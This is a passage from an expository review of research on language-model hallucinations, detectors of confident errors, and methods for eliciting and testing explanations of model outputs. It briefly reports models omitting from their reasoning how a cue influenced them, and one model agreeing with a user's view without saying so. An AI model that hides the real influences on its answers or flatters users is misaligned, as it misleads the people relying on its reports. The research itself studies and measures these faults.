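They found the same kind of relationship for the number of parameters in the model and for the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" sets it apart, so the ratio is 7. Formulas fitted to the artificial data also predicted error rates after fine-tuning on ordinary language. Their average relative error was 8%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%.

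Larger models made more of these errors, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The two findings are compatible if larger models make more errors only on rare facts that compete with a common one. Every rare fact in the artificial data had such a competitor, but many real ones do not.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in real questions by asking six models who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. They measured the popularity of each name by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Depending on the topic, about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer. Between 20% and 40% appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia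 articles than the right answer did, as might happen if a model named a film's producer instead of its director.

The 40–70% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would be about 50% if wrong answers were as popular as right ones. The median popularity on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong shows how much the pattern varied.

| Question | Right answer | GPT-3.5's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
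| Who directed this film? | 21 | 5 |
| Who performed this song? | 31.5 | 39 |
| Where was this player born? | 75 | 186 |

Answers shift strongly towards popular ones only for birthplaces, where GPT-3.5 also repeatedly gave the same few cities. For film directors, the shift is in the opposite direction.

Newer models do not simply prefer famous names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and offer two similar candidates, one of whom a single fact rules out. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong candidate in 8.2% of cases when that candidate was the more famous of the two, and in 13.5% when they were not. The error rate was lower when the wrong candidate was more famous in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting.

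Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the errors. With low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 699 times, and in 61% of those cases it correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for both candidates. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more specific association, such as one between a person and an award or an employer, overrides the deciding fact. This remains a hypothesis because they could not measure how often these associations appeared in the models' training data.

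Ni and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more confident in its wrong answers when more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject and the answer. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs after they controlled for the popularity of each name, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. The correlation was weaker in the other models, and among the Qwen2.5 models it was no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. These results are observational, so they cannot show that learned associations cause the confidence.

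### An experiment with 20,000 invented people

Wang and colleagues tested the causal claim by controlling the strength of the association. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to particular attribute values, then gave each person the linked value with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the surname goes from carrying no information about the value to determining it completely.

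The pretraining text described 10,000 of these people, each in 50 different wordings. Fine-tuning then taught the models to answer questions, using 30 question-and-answer pairs for each of 5,000 people from that text. To test detectors, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the pretraining text and changed only their middle names to create 2,000 unknown people. They asked the model for each person's birthplace. A good detector would give higher scores to the answers about unknown people.

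The researchers tested three detectors based on token probabilities, one based on attention and a linear probe. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at ρ = 0.9. As ρ rose, the models also more often gave unknown people the birthplace associated with their surname, which is direct evidence that the models relied on this association. The detectors also got worse when the researchers taught the biographies to SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

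The association can also involve a question's wording instead of names. In another version, questions about a person's profession tended to use one fixed wording. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, separated known from unknown people almost perfectly without this link, but poorly when the link was strong.

### Why a strong association hides errors

Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities and the model knows nothing about a person except the surname. The city that goes with the surname is right with probability

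ρ + (1 − ρ) / 200

The table gives this probability, along with the entropy of the model's guess if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

| ρ | Chance that the surname's city is right | Entropy of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5.30 nats |
| 0.5 | 50.25% | 3.33 nats |
| 0.9 | 90.05% | 0.85 nats |

If the model has memorised a person's birthplace perfectly, the entropy of its answer is zero, so an unknown person is easy to spot at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.9, the entropy gap between known and unknown people is much smaller, and imperfect memory can close it. A known person whose birthplace the model recalls with 90% confidence then looks the same as an unknown one.

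Wrong guesses about unknown people are even harder to find. At ρ = 0.9, about one guess in ten would be wrong for new people from the same population, but every guess has the same 90% confidence, so no confidence threshold can separate the wrong guesses from the right ones.

Wang and colleagues tested only whether detectors could recognise unknown people. These people were invented and had no true birthplace, so every answer about them counted as a hallucination. At ρ = 0.9, most of the same guesses would have been right for real people from the same population. The experiment therefore shows that detectors can no longer tell a remembered answer from an inferred one, but does not measure how often the inferred answers are false.

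### Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can fine-tune a model to decline questions about people it does not know. Wang and colleagues added questions about unknown people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. They tested models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known people and 5,000 new unknown ones.

As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from declining questions they should have been able to answer. One explanation is that the training required different answers for people with the same surname. A model that relies mainly on the surname has little basis for distinguishing the known people from the unknown ones, so it makes both kinds of mistake. Learning to decline questions about one attribute did not carry over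 to the others.

Larger models did no better, and Wang and colleagues describe these hallucinations as "immune to model scaling". The experiments with "I don't know" support this only for models of up to about 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### The test on SimpleQA

Nobody knows the value of ρ for a fact in real training data, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate the strength of an association. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B the questions in SimpleQA, ten times each, and took each model's most common answer. A language model then picked out the names and terms in the question and the answer. The measure of association was the Jaccard similarity:

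J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

If 30 articles mention both and 1,000 mention at least one, J is 0.03. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by J. In groups with higher J, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. The researchers also ran the detectors from the first experiment for the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. In the group with the highest J, most of the detectors did little better than guessing.

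When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" had a J of 0.079 with the wrong answer and 0.010 with the right one. Adve's name had a J of less than 0.001 with either, so her profession is more likely than her name to have caused the error.

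However, two names can share many articles because they are related in fact. Paris and France often appear together because Paris is in France, and a model should be confident about that. Ni and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's right answers shared a median of 9 articles with the film in the question, compared with 2 for its wrong answers. A well-calibrated model should therefore show some of the rise in confidence with J.

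The drop in AUROC is better evidence, because each AUROC compares right and wrong answers within a group of similar J. But the groups may differ in other ways. Wrong answers with a high J may more often be near misses, such as naming a society that elected the same person in another year. A counterfactual edit would test the explanation more directly. If deleting "computer scientist" from the question about Adve changed the answer, the model would have been relying on the profession.

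### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also prove that confidence must fail as a signal in kernel regression, a simple kind of model. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by combining the labels of the training examples, usually giving more weight to similar ones. In their version, each label is +1 or −1, and the model's confidence is the absolute value of its output.

The inputs fall into two regions. In the correlated region, a visible pattern gives the right label 99% of the time, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on the positive side and −0.98 on the negative side. In the noisy region, each label is a coin toss, and the model can only memorise it. The theorem concerns a model that fits every training example exactly and still generalises well. For an input x in the correlated region, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

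|f(x)| ≥ 0.98 − C / (δN^α)

Here f(x) is the model's output, N is the number of training examples, and C and α are positive constants. The last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. With C = 1, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a million examples would reduce it to 0.02, so the confidence would be at least 0.96.

This holds for new inputs. A detector that flags answers with confidence below 0.9 would therefore accept nearly every answer in the correlated region, including the 1% that are wrong. The same detector works in the noisy region because the model's output is close to zero for new inputs but not for memorised ones.

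A model could avoid confident errors from learned associations by only memorising its training examples. If its kernel is so narrow that it responds only to exact matches, the model outputs zero for every new input. This makes new inputs trivial to detect, but the model is useless for handling them.

The theorem covers only thresholds below 0.98. The model fits its training labels exactly, so its confidence on them is 1, and in the ideal case a threshold of 0.99 would still separate memorised answers from new ones. Real models may not preserve this narrow gap. The result extends to neural networks, including the transformers behind current chatbots, only in the limit of very wide layers. It does not cover detectors that use information other than confidence.

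### Evidence from ordinary models

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found similar failures without planting any association. They asked Llama 3 8B for facts from Wikidata, a public database, and separated its errors by how strongly they depended on the name in the question. They measured this by blocking the model's attention to the name and recording how far the probabilities of its possible answers shifted. They classed an error as "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. An error of this kind might be giving Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that many texts mention alongside him.

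About 16% of the errors were associated. The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Detector | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

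Training the model to decline had the same weakness. After training on associated errors, the model declined 33% of new questions of that kind, compared with 82% of new questions of the other kind after training on the other errors.

Some of this follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if it depended on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so a probe that detects this dependence can hardly distinguish the two. But they did not sort errors by the probability of the answer, and the detector that uses this probability also failed. Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of all answers about the most popular group and 1% about the least popular, so ordinary users may encounter them often.

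*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause: the training that turns a base model into a chat model. The study compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The chat versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a probability of at least 95%; for Mistral-7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on chat models. In three model families, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common when the chat version received the same plain prompts as the base model, so the chat format cannot account for the whole increase.

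The two causes may work together, with associations influencing which wrong answer a model gives and later training raising that answer's probability. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, the models went through the same stages of training and differed only in ρ, which shows that associations have an effect of their own. But Huang and colleagues' base models had presumably learned the usual associations from their pretraining text, and at most 0.5% of their answers were confident errors. In ordinary models, an association may therefore seldom produce near-certainty without the later training.

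### Partial remedies

Ni and colleagues used popularity to correct models' confidence. They trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right, using the answer's probability, the popularity of the two names and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Across six models, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

A standard recalibration that used only the answer's probability achieved most of this drop, reaching 0.305, but it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. Adding the number of shared articles did improve this, raising the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. With all the popularity data, the method correctly classed 91% of film answers as right or wrong, up from 82%, but for birthplaces the share rose only from 69% to 72%.

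Counting the articles that mention both a person and a place is a crude way to check a claim against outside evidence. It could flag the claim that Velkov, a private individual, was born in Russia, because no article would mention Velkov. It would be less useful for checking a claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because many articles mention both.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes how the model chooses its answer. It runs the model on the full prompt and again with the neglected word hidden, and scores each candidate y by

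score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word hidden)

Suppose the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 40% with "singer" in the prompt and 50% without it, and gives a real singer 10% and 1%. The scores are −0.22 and 2.30, so the method picks the singer. On one of the researchers' own tests, the method raised Mistral-7B's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. It needs access to the model's probabilities, and it helps only if the prompt contains a word that points to the right answer, which a question about Velkov's birthplace does not.

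Hu and colleagues tested detectors that consult outside evidence, which Wang and colleagues did not. They used their questions about scientists, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B. A checker that compared the description with full profiles of both candidates reached an AUROC of 0.987, while detectors without evidence had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. Models also made fewer errors when both profiles were in the prompt. Six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting then made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%, down from 37.2%. In both tests the researchers supplied the correct profiles, whereas a deployed system would have to find them.

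## Getting a model to give reasons

Outside evidence can show that an answer is wrong without showing why the model gave it. Developers have several ways to make a model give reasons along with its answer, and these methods differ in what they guarantee.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting from a selected passage** | The predictor used nothing else | What led to the selection |
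| **Deleting words and measuring the effect** | Each score is a measured change in the output | How the words work together |
| **Writing an explanation after the answer** | Nothing about how the answer arose | Everything that led to the answer |
| **Writing an explanation before the answer** | The text could influence the answer | Whether it did |
| **Running the reasoning as a program** | The answer follows from the program | Why the model wrote that program |
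| **Quoting a source** | A reader can check the claim | Whether the source influenced the answer |

### Predicting from a selected passage

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model from two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words, called the rationale, and a predictor makes its prediction from those words alone. They tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's look, smell and other qualities. In one review that gave five stars for look, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

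The training data contains ratings but no rationales. Training therefore minimises a cost that rewards selections from which the predictor can work out the rating:

cost = ‖prediction − rating‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it does not. The first term is the prediction error, and the second grows with the number of selected words. The third counts switches between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. The six words about the beer's colour cause two switches, while six scattered words would cause twelve. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter. Because zₜ can only be 0 or 1, the loss does not change smoothly with the selection, so training samples several selections and makes those with low loss more likely.

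People had marked which sentences discuss which quality in 994 beer reviews. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that selected words by attention. For how the beer feels in the mouth, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. These results show that the selections are plausible. The design guarantees faithfulness, but only for the predictor.

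Because the selector reads the whole review, its choice of words can encode the label. For example, it could select the word "the" for a good beer and "a" for a bad one. The predictor can learn this code and score well, and the training objective even favours it, because it penalises longer selections. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the usual training as cooperative, with both networks optimised for the same prediction, so that goal does nothing to discourage a code. A less obvious case would be a selector that recognises a prestigious brand and then picks a flattering phrase about colour. The phrase would look like a good reason even though the selector chose it because of the brand.

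The 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* notes that training the selector and predictor together is difficult when only the labels guide them, and describes an alternative that separates selection from prediction. Separate training no longer rewards the selector for signalling the label to the predictor through its choice of words. But if the selector still picks different kinds of words for different labels, the predictor can learn that pattern.

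### Measuring the influence of each word

Attribution methods assign each part of the input a score for its influence on the output, and they work on models that nobody designed to explain themselves. One of the simplest is input ablation, which deletes part of the input and runs the model again. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write it as

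T(M, x, x̃) = d(M(x), M(x \ x̃))

M(x) is the model's output for input x, x \ x̃ is the input without the part x̃, and d measures the difference between the two outputs. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was dull, boring" a 95% probability of being unfavourable. Ablation might produce these invented results:

| Deleted words | Probability of "unfavourable" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "film" | 94% | 1 point |
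| "dull" | 92% | 3 points |
| "boring" | 91% | 4 points |
| "dull" and "boring" | 50% | 45 points |

If either of two adjectives is enough to produce the model's answer, deleting one word at a time makes both look unimportant. Testing every combination of deletions would solve this, but a 20-word sentence has over a million combinations. Deleting words also damages the sentence, which can itself change the model's answer.

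A model already computes attention weights when it produces an answer, so using them to explain that answer takes little extra computation. They are positive numbers that add up to 1 and set how much each position in the text contributes to a combined representation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared them with gradient-based scores, which estimate how much the output would change if a word's internal representation changed slightly. The two often did not correlate. They also found that very different attention weights could give equivalent predictions.

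For example, if three positions contribute the values 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted total is 0.68. Swapping the first two weights leaves the total unchanged but makes a different word look most important. In a real network, two positions can have similar values because the representation of one word often includes information about its neighbours.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests:

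- comparing learned attention with equal weights for every word;
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs;
- putting the weights into a separate diagnostic model;
- training a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention.

In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter found alternative attention weights that preserved a model's predictions, but these weights did poorly in their diagnostic model. They concluded that earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention for explaining predictions.

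The two sets of results are compatible. Learned weights can contain real information about which words matter for a task even if other weights would produce the same output. Testing whether an output depended on a word still requires changing that word. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, described the debate as unlikely to end soon. Wiegreffe and Pinter studied recurrent networks, an older design. Current models have many attention heads in many layers, so there is no single set of weights to read.

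### Explanations in free text

A sentence can explain how particular words support an answer, which a list of those words cannot do. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added written explanations to SNLI and trained models to produce explanations along with their labels. According to *NILE* (2020), crowd workers first highlighted the words that could explain the label and then wrote an explanation using them. Some workers just copied the premise or hypothesis, and *NILE* leaves those examples out of its training data.

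The workers explained the correct label, not a model's prediction, so a model trained on their sentences may give a plausible reason that did not affect its answer. The explanations are also difficult to score, because people word the same reason in many ways. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers usually compare only 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

The order of answer and explanation determines which can influence the other. A model generates text from left to right, so the probability of the two together is one of these products:

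answer first: p(answer | question) × p(explanation | question, answer)

explanation first: p(explanation | question) × p(answer | question, explanation)

An explanation can affect a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer, and even then it may have no effect.

Writing the reasoning first can greatly improve accuracy on some tasks. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy on school maths problems from 24.6% to 80.9%, but left it at about 59% on e-SNLI. *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a test with visual puzzles, found that reasoning first helped some models and hurt others, and that the reasoning sometimes used up the space allowed for the answer.

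In their main experiment, Dhaini and colleagues compared explanations as teaching material. Each prompt contained six worked examples, with or without explanations from one of several sources. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Task | No explanations | Model's own | Human | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
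| Inference (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Logical expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgement | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| School maths | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's explanations helped on five of the six tasks, while the models' own explanations helped on only two. Human explanations improved results by only 0.2 points over no explanations, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, though Dhaini and colleagues suggest that they are especially valuable for inference.

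The content of the explanations also mattered. Shuffling GPT-4o-mini's explanations among examples of the same task lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points. However, a useful explanation need not be faithful. The models wrote their "own" explanations after being given the correct answers to questions they had got wrong, so these explanations could not explain the original errors. Choosing the explanations that scored highest on either of two faithfulness metrics raised average accuracy by only about one point, and the metrics disagreed on about half of the explanations.

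### Running the reasoning as a program

Lyu describes a way to make an answer depend on written reasoning. The model translates the question into a program, and a separate interpreter runs it to get the answer. For a question about a shop that sells three boxes of 12 pens and takes back five pens, the model might write "sold = 3 × 12", "returned = 5" and "answer = sold − returned". The interpreter then computes 31. The answer therefore always comes from the calculation the model wrote, and anyone can change a line and see how the answer changes.

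The guarantee covers only what happens after the program is written. Asked for Velkov's country of birth, a model could write "birthplace = Omsk" and "answer = country of birthplace". The interpreter would correctly return "Russia", but the model may have invented Omsk because of the surname. The program faithfully records how the interpreter got from Omsk to Russia but omits how the model arrived at Omsk, on which the answer depends.

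The method therefore suits arithmetic and planning, where most errors are in the steps. It helps less when the doubtful part is a fact the model supplies, or when the question depends on a judgement that is hard to express in code.

### Quoting a source

A chatbot can also support its answer with a quotation, such as one from a civil register entry that gives Omsk as Velkov's birthplace. The reader needs to check that the register exists, that it contains the quoted words, that the entry is about the same Velkov and that it supports the claim.

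None of these checks shows why the model answered "Omsk", since it may have guessed first and then searched for a document that agreed. Even when the document is in the prompt from the start, the model may rely on memory instead, as models did in McKenna and colleagues' experiments. An analyst could test whether the register influenced the answer by changing "Omsk" to "Perm" in the document and asking again.

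A justification is often all that a user needs. Someone filling in a form, for example, only needs the right birthplace, which the register can confirm. A developer deciding whether to trust the model with a thousand other names needs an explanation of how it reached its answer, because those people may have no register entry. Searching for support after choosing an answer also tends to miss contrary evidence, so a quotation can be real even when the sources are poorly chosen.

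### Training models to explain themselves

Li and colleagues used the results of experiments on a model as training data for explanations. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the model's answers with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Whole explanation correct | F1 score for whether the answer changes |
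|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Its 8.9% score probably makes it look worse than it was, because always predicting "no change" should be right whenever the hint has no effect. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and still show a large gain.

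Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself. The advantage was smaller on a second task, in which they replaced some of Qwen's activations for one sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", with those for a similar sentence about Rome. Qwen and Llama had to predict the effect on Qwen's output. Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

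The results on the hint task have a simpler explanation. The trained copy started with the same parameters as the original, so it could answer the question as if the hint were missing and report the result. It could then predict the original's behaviour well without any insight into how the original works. The prediction would still be useful, because a user could learn from it that the answer depended on the hint. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations by experiment when the stakes are high.

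Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to mention such influences in the reasoning they write before answering, where models often omit them. They added cues to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model, the simulator, then read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

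F = 1 if g(xₒ, rₒ, yₒ, x_c) = y_c, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the simulator, and xₒ, rₒ and yₒ are the original question, reasoning and answer. x_c is the question without the cue, and y_c is the model's actual answer to it. If the simulator was wrong, the model made up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it stated how the cue had affected it. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

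For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected on SNLI questions from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it still agreed, but it first gave reasons for the opposite answer and then wrote that it would adjust to the user's view.

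The gains were much smaller outside this kind of cue. When the altered question was a related one, rather than the same question without a cue, the benefit of reading the reasoning rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on SNLI. On two other datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because the reasoning was more informative. Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Developers who used this training would therefore still need to test the influences that matter in their task.

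*FaithLM* (2024) repeatedly revises explanations, and the prompts that elicit them, to raise their scores on a faithfulness metric. The results can be no better than the metric, and the two metrics that Dhaini and colleagues used disagreed, which shows how much the choice of metric matters.

### Explanations that defend a mistake

Asking for reasons can also add errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no and added that 13 × 745 = 9677. When they asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. They use the term "snowballed hallucination" for a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but identifies as false when asked about it separately.

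"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models began with "yes" or "no" over 95% of the time, before doing any of the work the question required. The explanation then had to continue from that answer.

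| Model | Wrong answers | False supporting claims that the model later recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 94% |

The error rates reflect the design of the test. All the numbers were prime, and none of the senators or flight routes existed, so a model biased towards the wrong answer would fail most of the questions. GPT-4 did far worse than chance, which suggests such a bias. The recognition rates have a similar weakness, because the right answer to a question about a false factor or flight is always "no". A model that tended to answer "no" would therefore appear to recognise false claims. Including questions about true claims would help distinguish recognition from this tendency.

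Reasoning before answering removed most of the errors for two of the models. After Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4's error rate fell to 4% and GPT-3.5's to 9%, but Llama 2's stayed at 67%. The added instruction was much less effective when each question combined three problems, such as three pairs of cities. GPT-4 then got 57% wrong, and an average of 78% of those errors included a claim that it could recognise as false when the claim was presented separately. Sampling more varied answers did not help.

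### Whether later models correct themselves

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters withdrew their wrong answers. They collected wrong answers that each model contradicted when asked about the facts separately, then let the model continue writing after each one. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26% of these answers on one dataset and 15% on another. The other two models withdrew between 2% and 13%.

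Yang and Jia also trained a probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the models' own answers, it predicted whether a model would withdraw an answer better than whether the answer was correct. When they shifted the activations towards the pattern for wrong answers, the models withdrew more than 70% of their answers. A model that defends a falsehood may therefore not be doing so knowingly. It may be able to give the fact it needs in a separate session without that fact affecting its activations when it answers.

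Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" measures how much less often the model recovers from its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reached the right answer after 60 of 100 errors in the user's message, but after only 21 of the same errors in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Tsui inserted these errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often models miss mistakes they make naturally. When natural errors that a model had left uncorrected were presented as the user's, it caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

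Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, probably because typical examples in their training data contain dozens of phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", compared with none in typical examples of ordinary fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

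Reasoning models can still carry an early mistake through to their final answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the final answer was usually wrong when the first step was wrong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers to SimpleQA questions. On average, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The model then repeated it, often with invented details. Extra reasoning is more useful for checking a calculation than for answering a question about a fact the model never learned.

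*PHRBench* (2026) tested how 18 models respond to a false statement already in the prompt, as happens when one program passes its output to another. Accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower than with a true statement in the same place, and GPT-5.2's fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Larger models corrected the false statement more often, but in several model families they also lost more accuracy. Few responses both corrected the statement and reached the right answer. GPT-5.2's responses averaged about 45 tokens, so its result is weak evidence of how it would do with room to reason at length.

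## Testing an explanation by changing the input

If a model answered "Russia" because of a surname, a different surname should change the answer. If it relied on one phrase in a review, deleting that phrase should change its output. Researchers can therefore test an explanation without looking inside the model. The least demanding tests check whether the words an explanation highlights influenced the output, and the most demanding check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

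### Erasing the rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for a rationale. Both use the model's probability for the label it predicted from the full input:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.92 probability of being negative. Removing the rationale lowers the probability to 0.35, and keeping only the rationale gives 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, so the prediction depended heavily on the words in the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so those words are almost enough by themselves. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

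The two scores detect different faults. When either "dull" or "boring" is enough for the prediction, a rationale with only "dull" is sufficient but not comprehensive. A rationale that includes the whole review would score well on both without explaining anything, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by importance, compute both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and average the results.

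The table compares three word-ranking methods with a random order. One method, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. "Agreement" measures how well a ranking puts the words people marked as evidence above the others, and a perfect score is 1.

| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Film reviews: agreement | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency | e-SNLI: agreement |
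|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.416 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.357 |

On film reviews, LIME scores best for faithfulness, but its word rankings match human judgments hardly better than a random order does. Attention matches human judgments best. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention preserves the prediction less well than keeping random words. The faithfulness scores favor LIME because it learns from the model's outputs on altered inputs, which is close to what the scores measure.

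A common objection to erasure is that the shortened texts are unnatural and unlike the model's training data, so some of the fall from 0.92 to 0.35 could come from damage to the sentence. The random ranking partly controls for this. Deleting random words from film reviews lowered the probability by only 0.058 on average, so damage alone does not explain the 0.187 drop with LIME. But deleting random words may harm the grammar less than deleting a key adjective or verb.

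Another method, ROAR, deletes the important words and retrains the model so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained model is a different model, and it may learn to use "predictable" once "dull" is gone, even if the original model ignored "predictable".

### Planting a known shortcut

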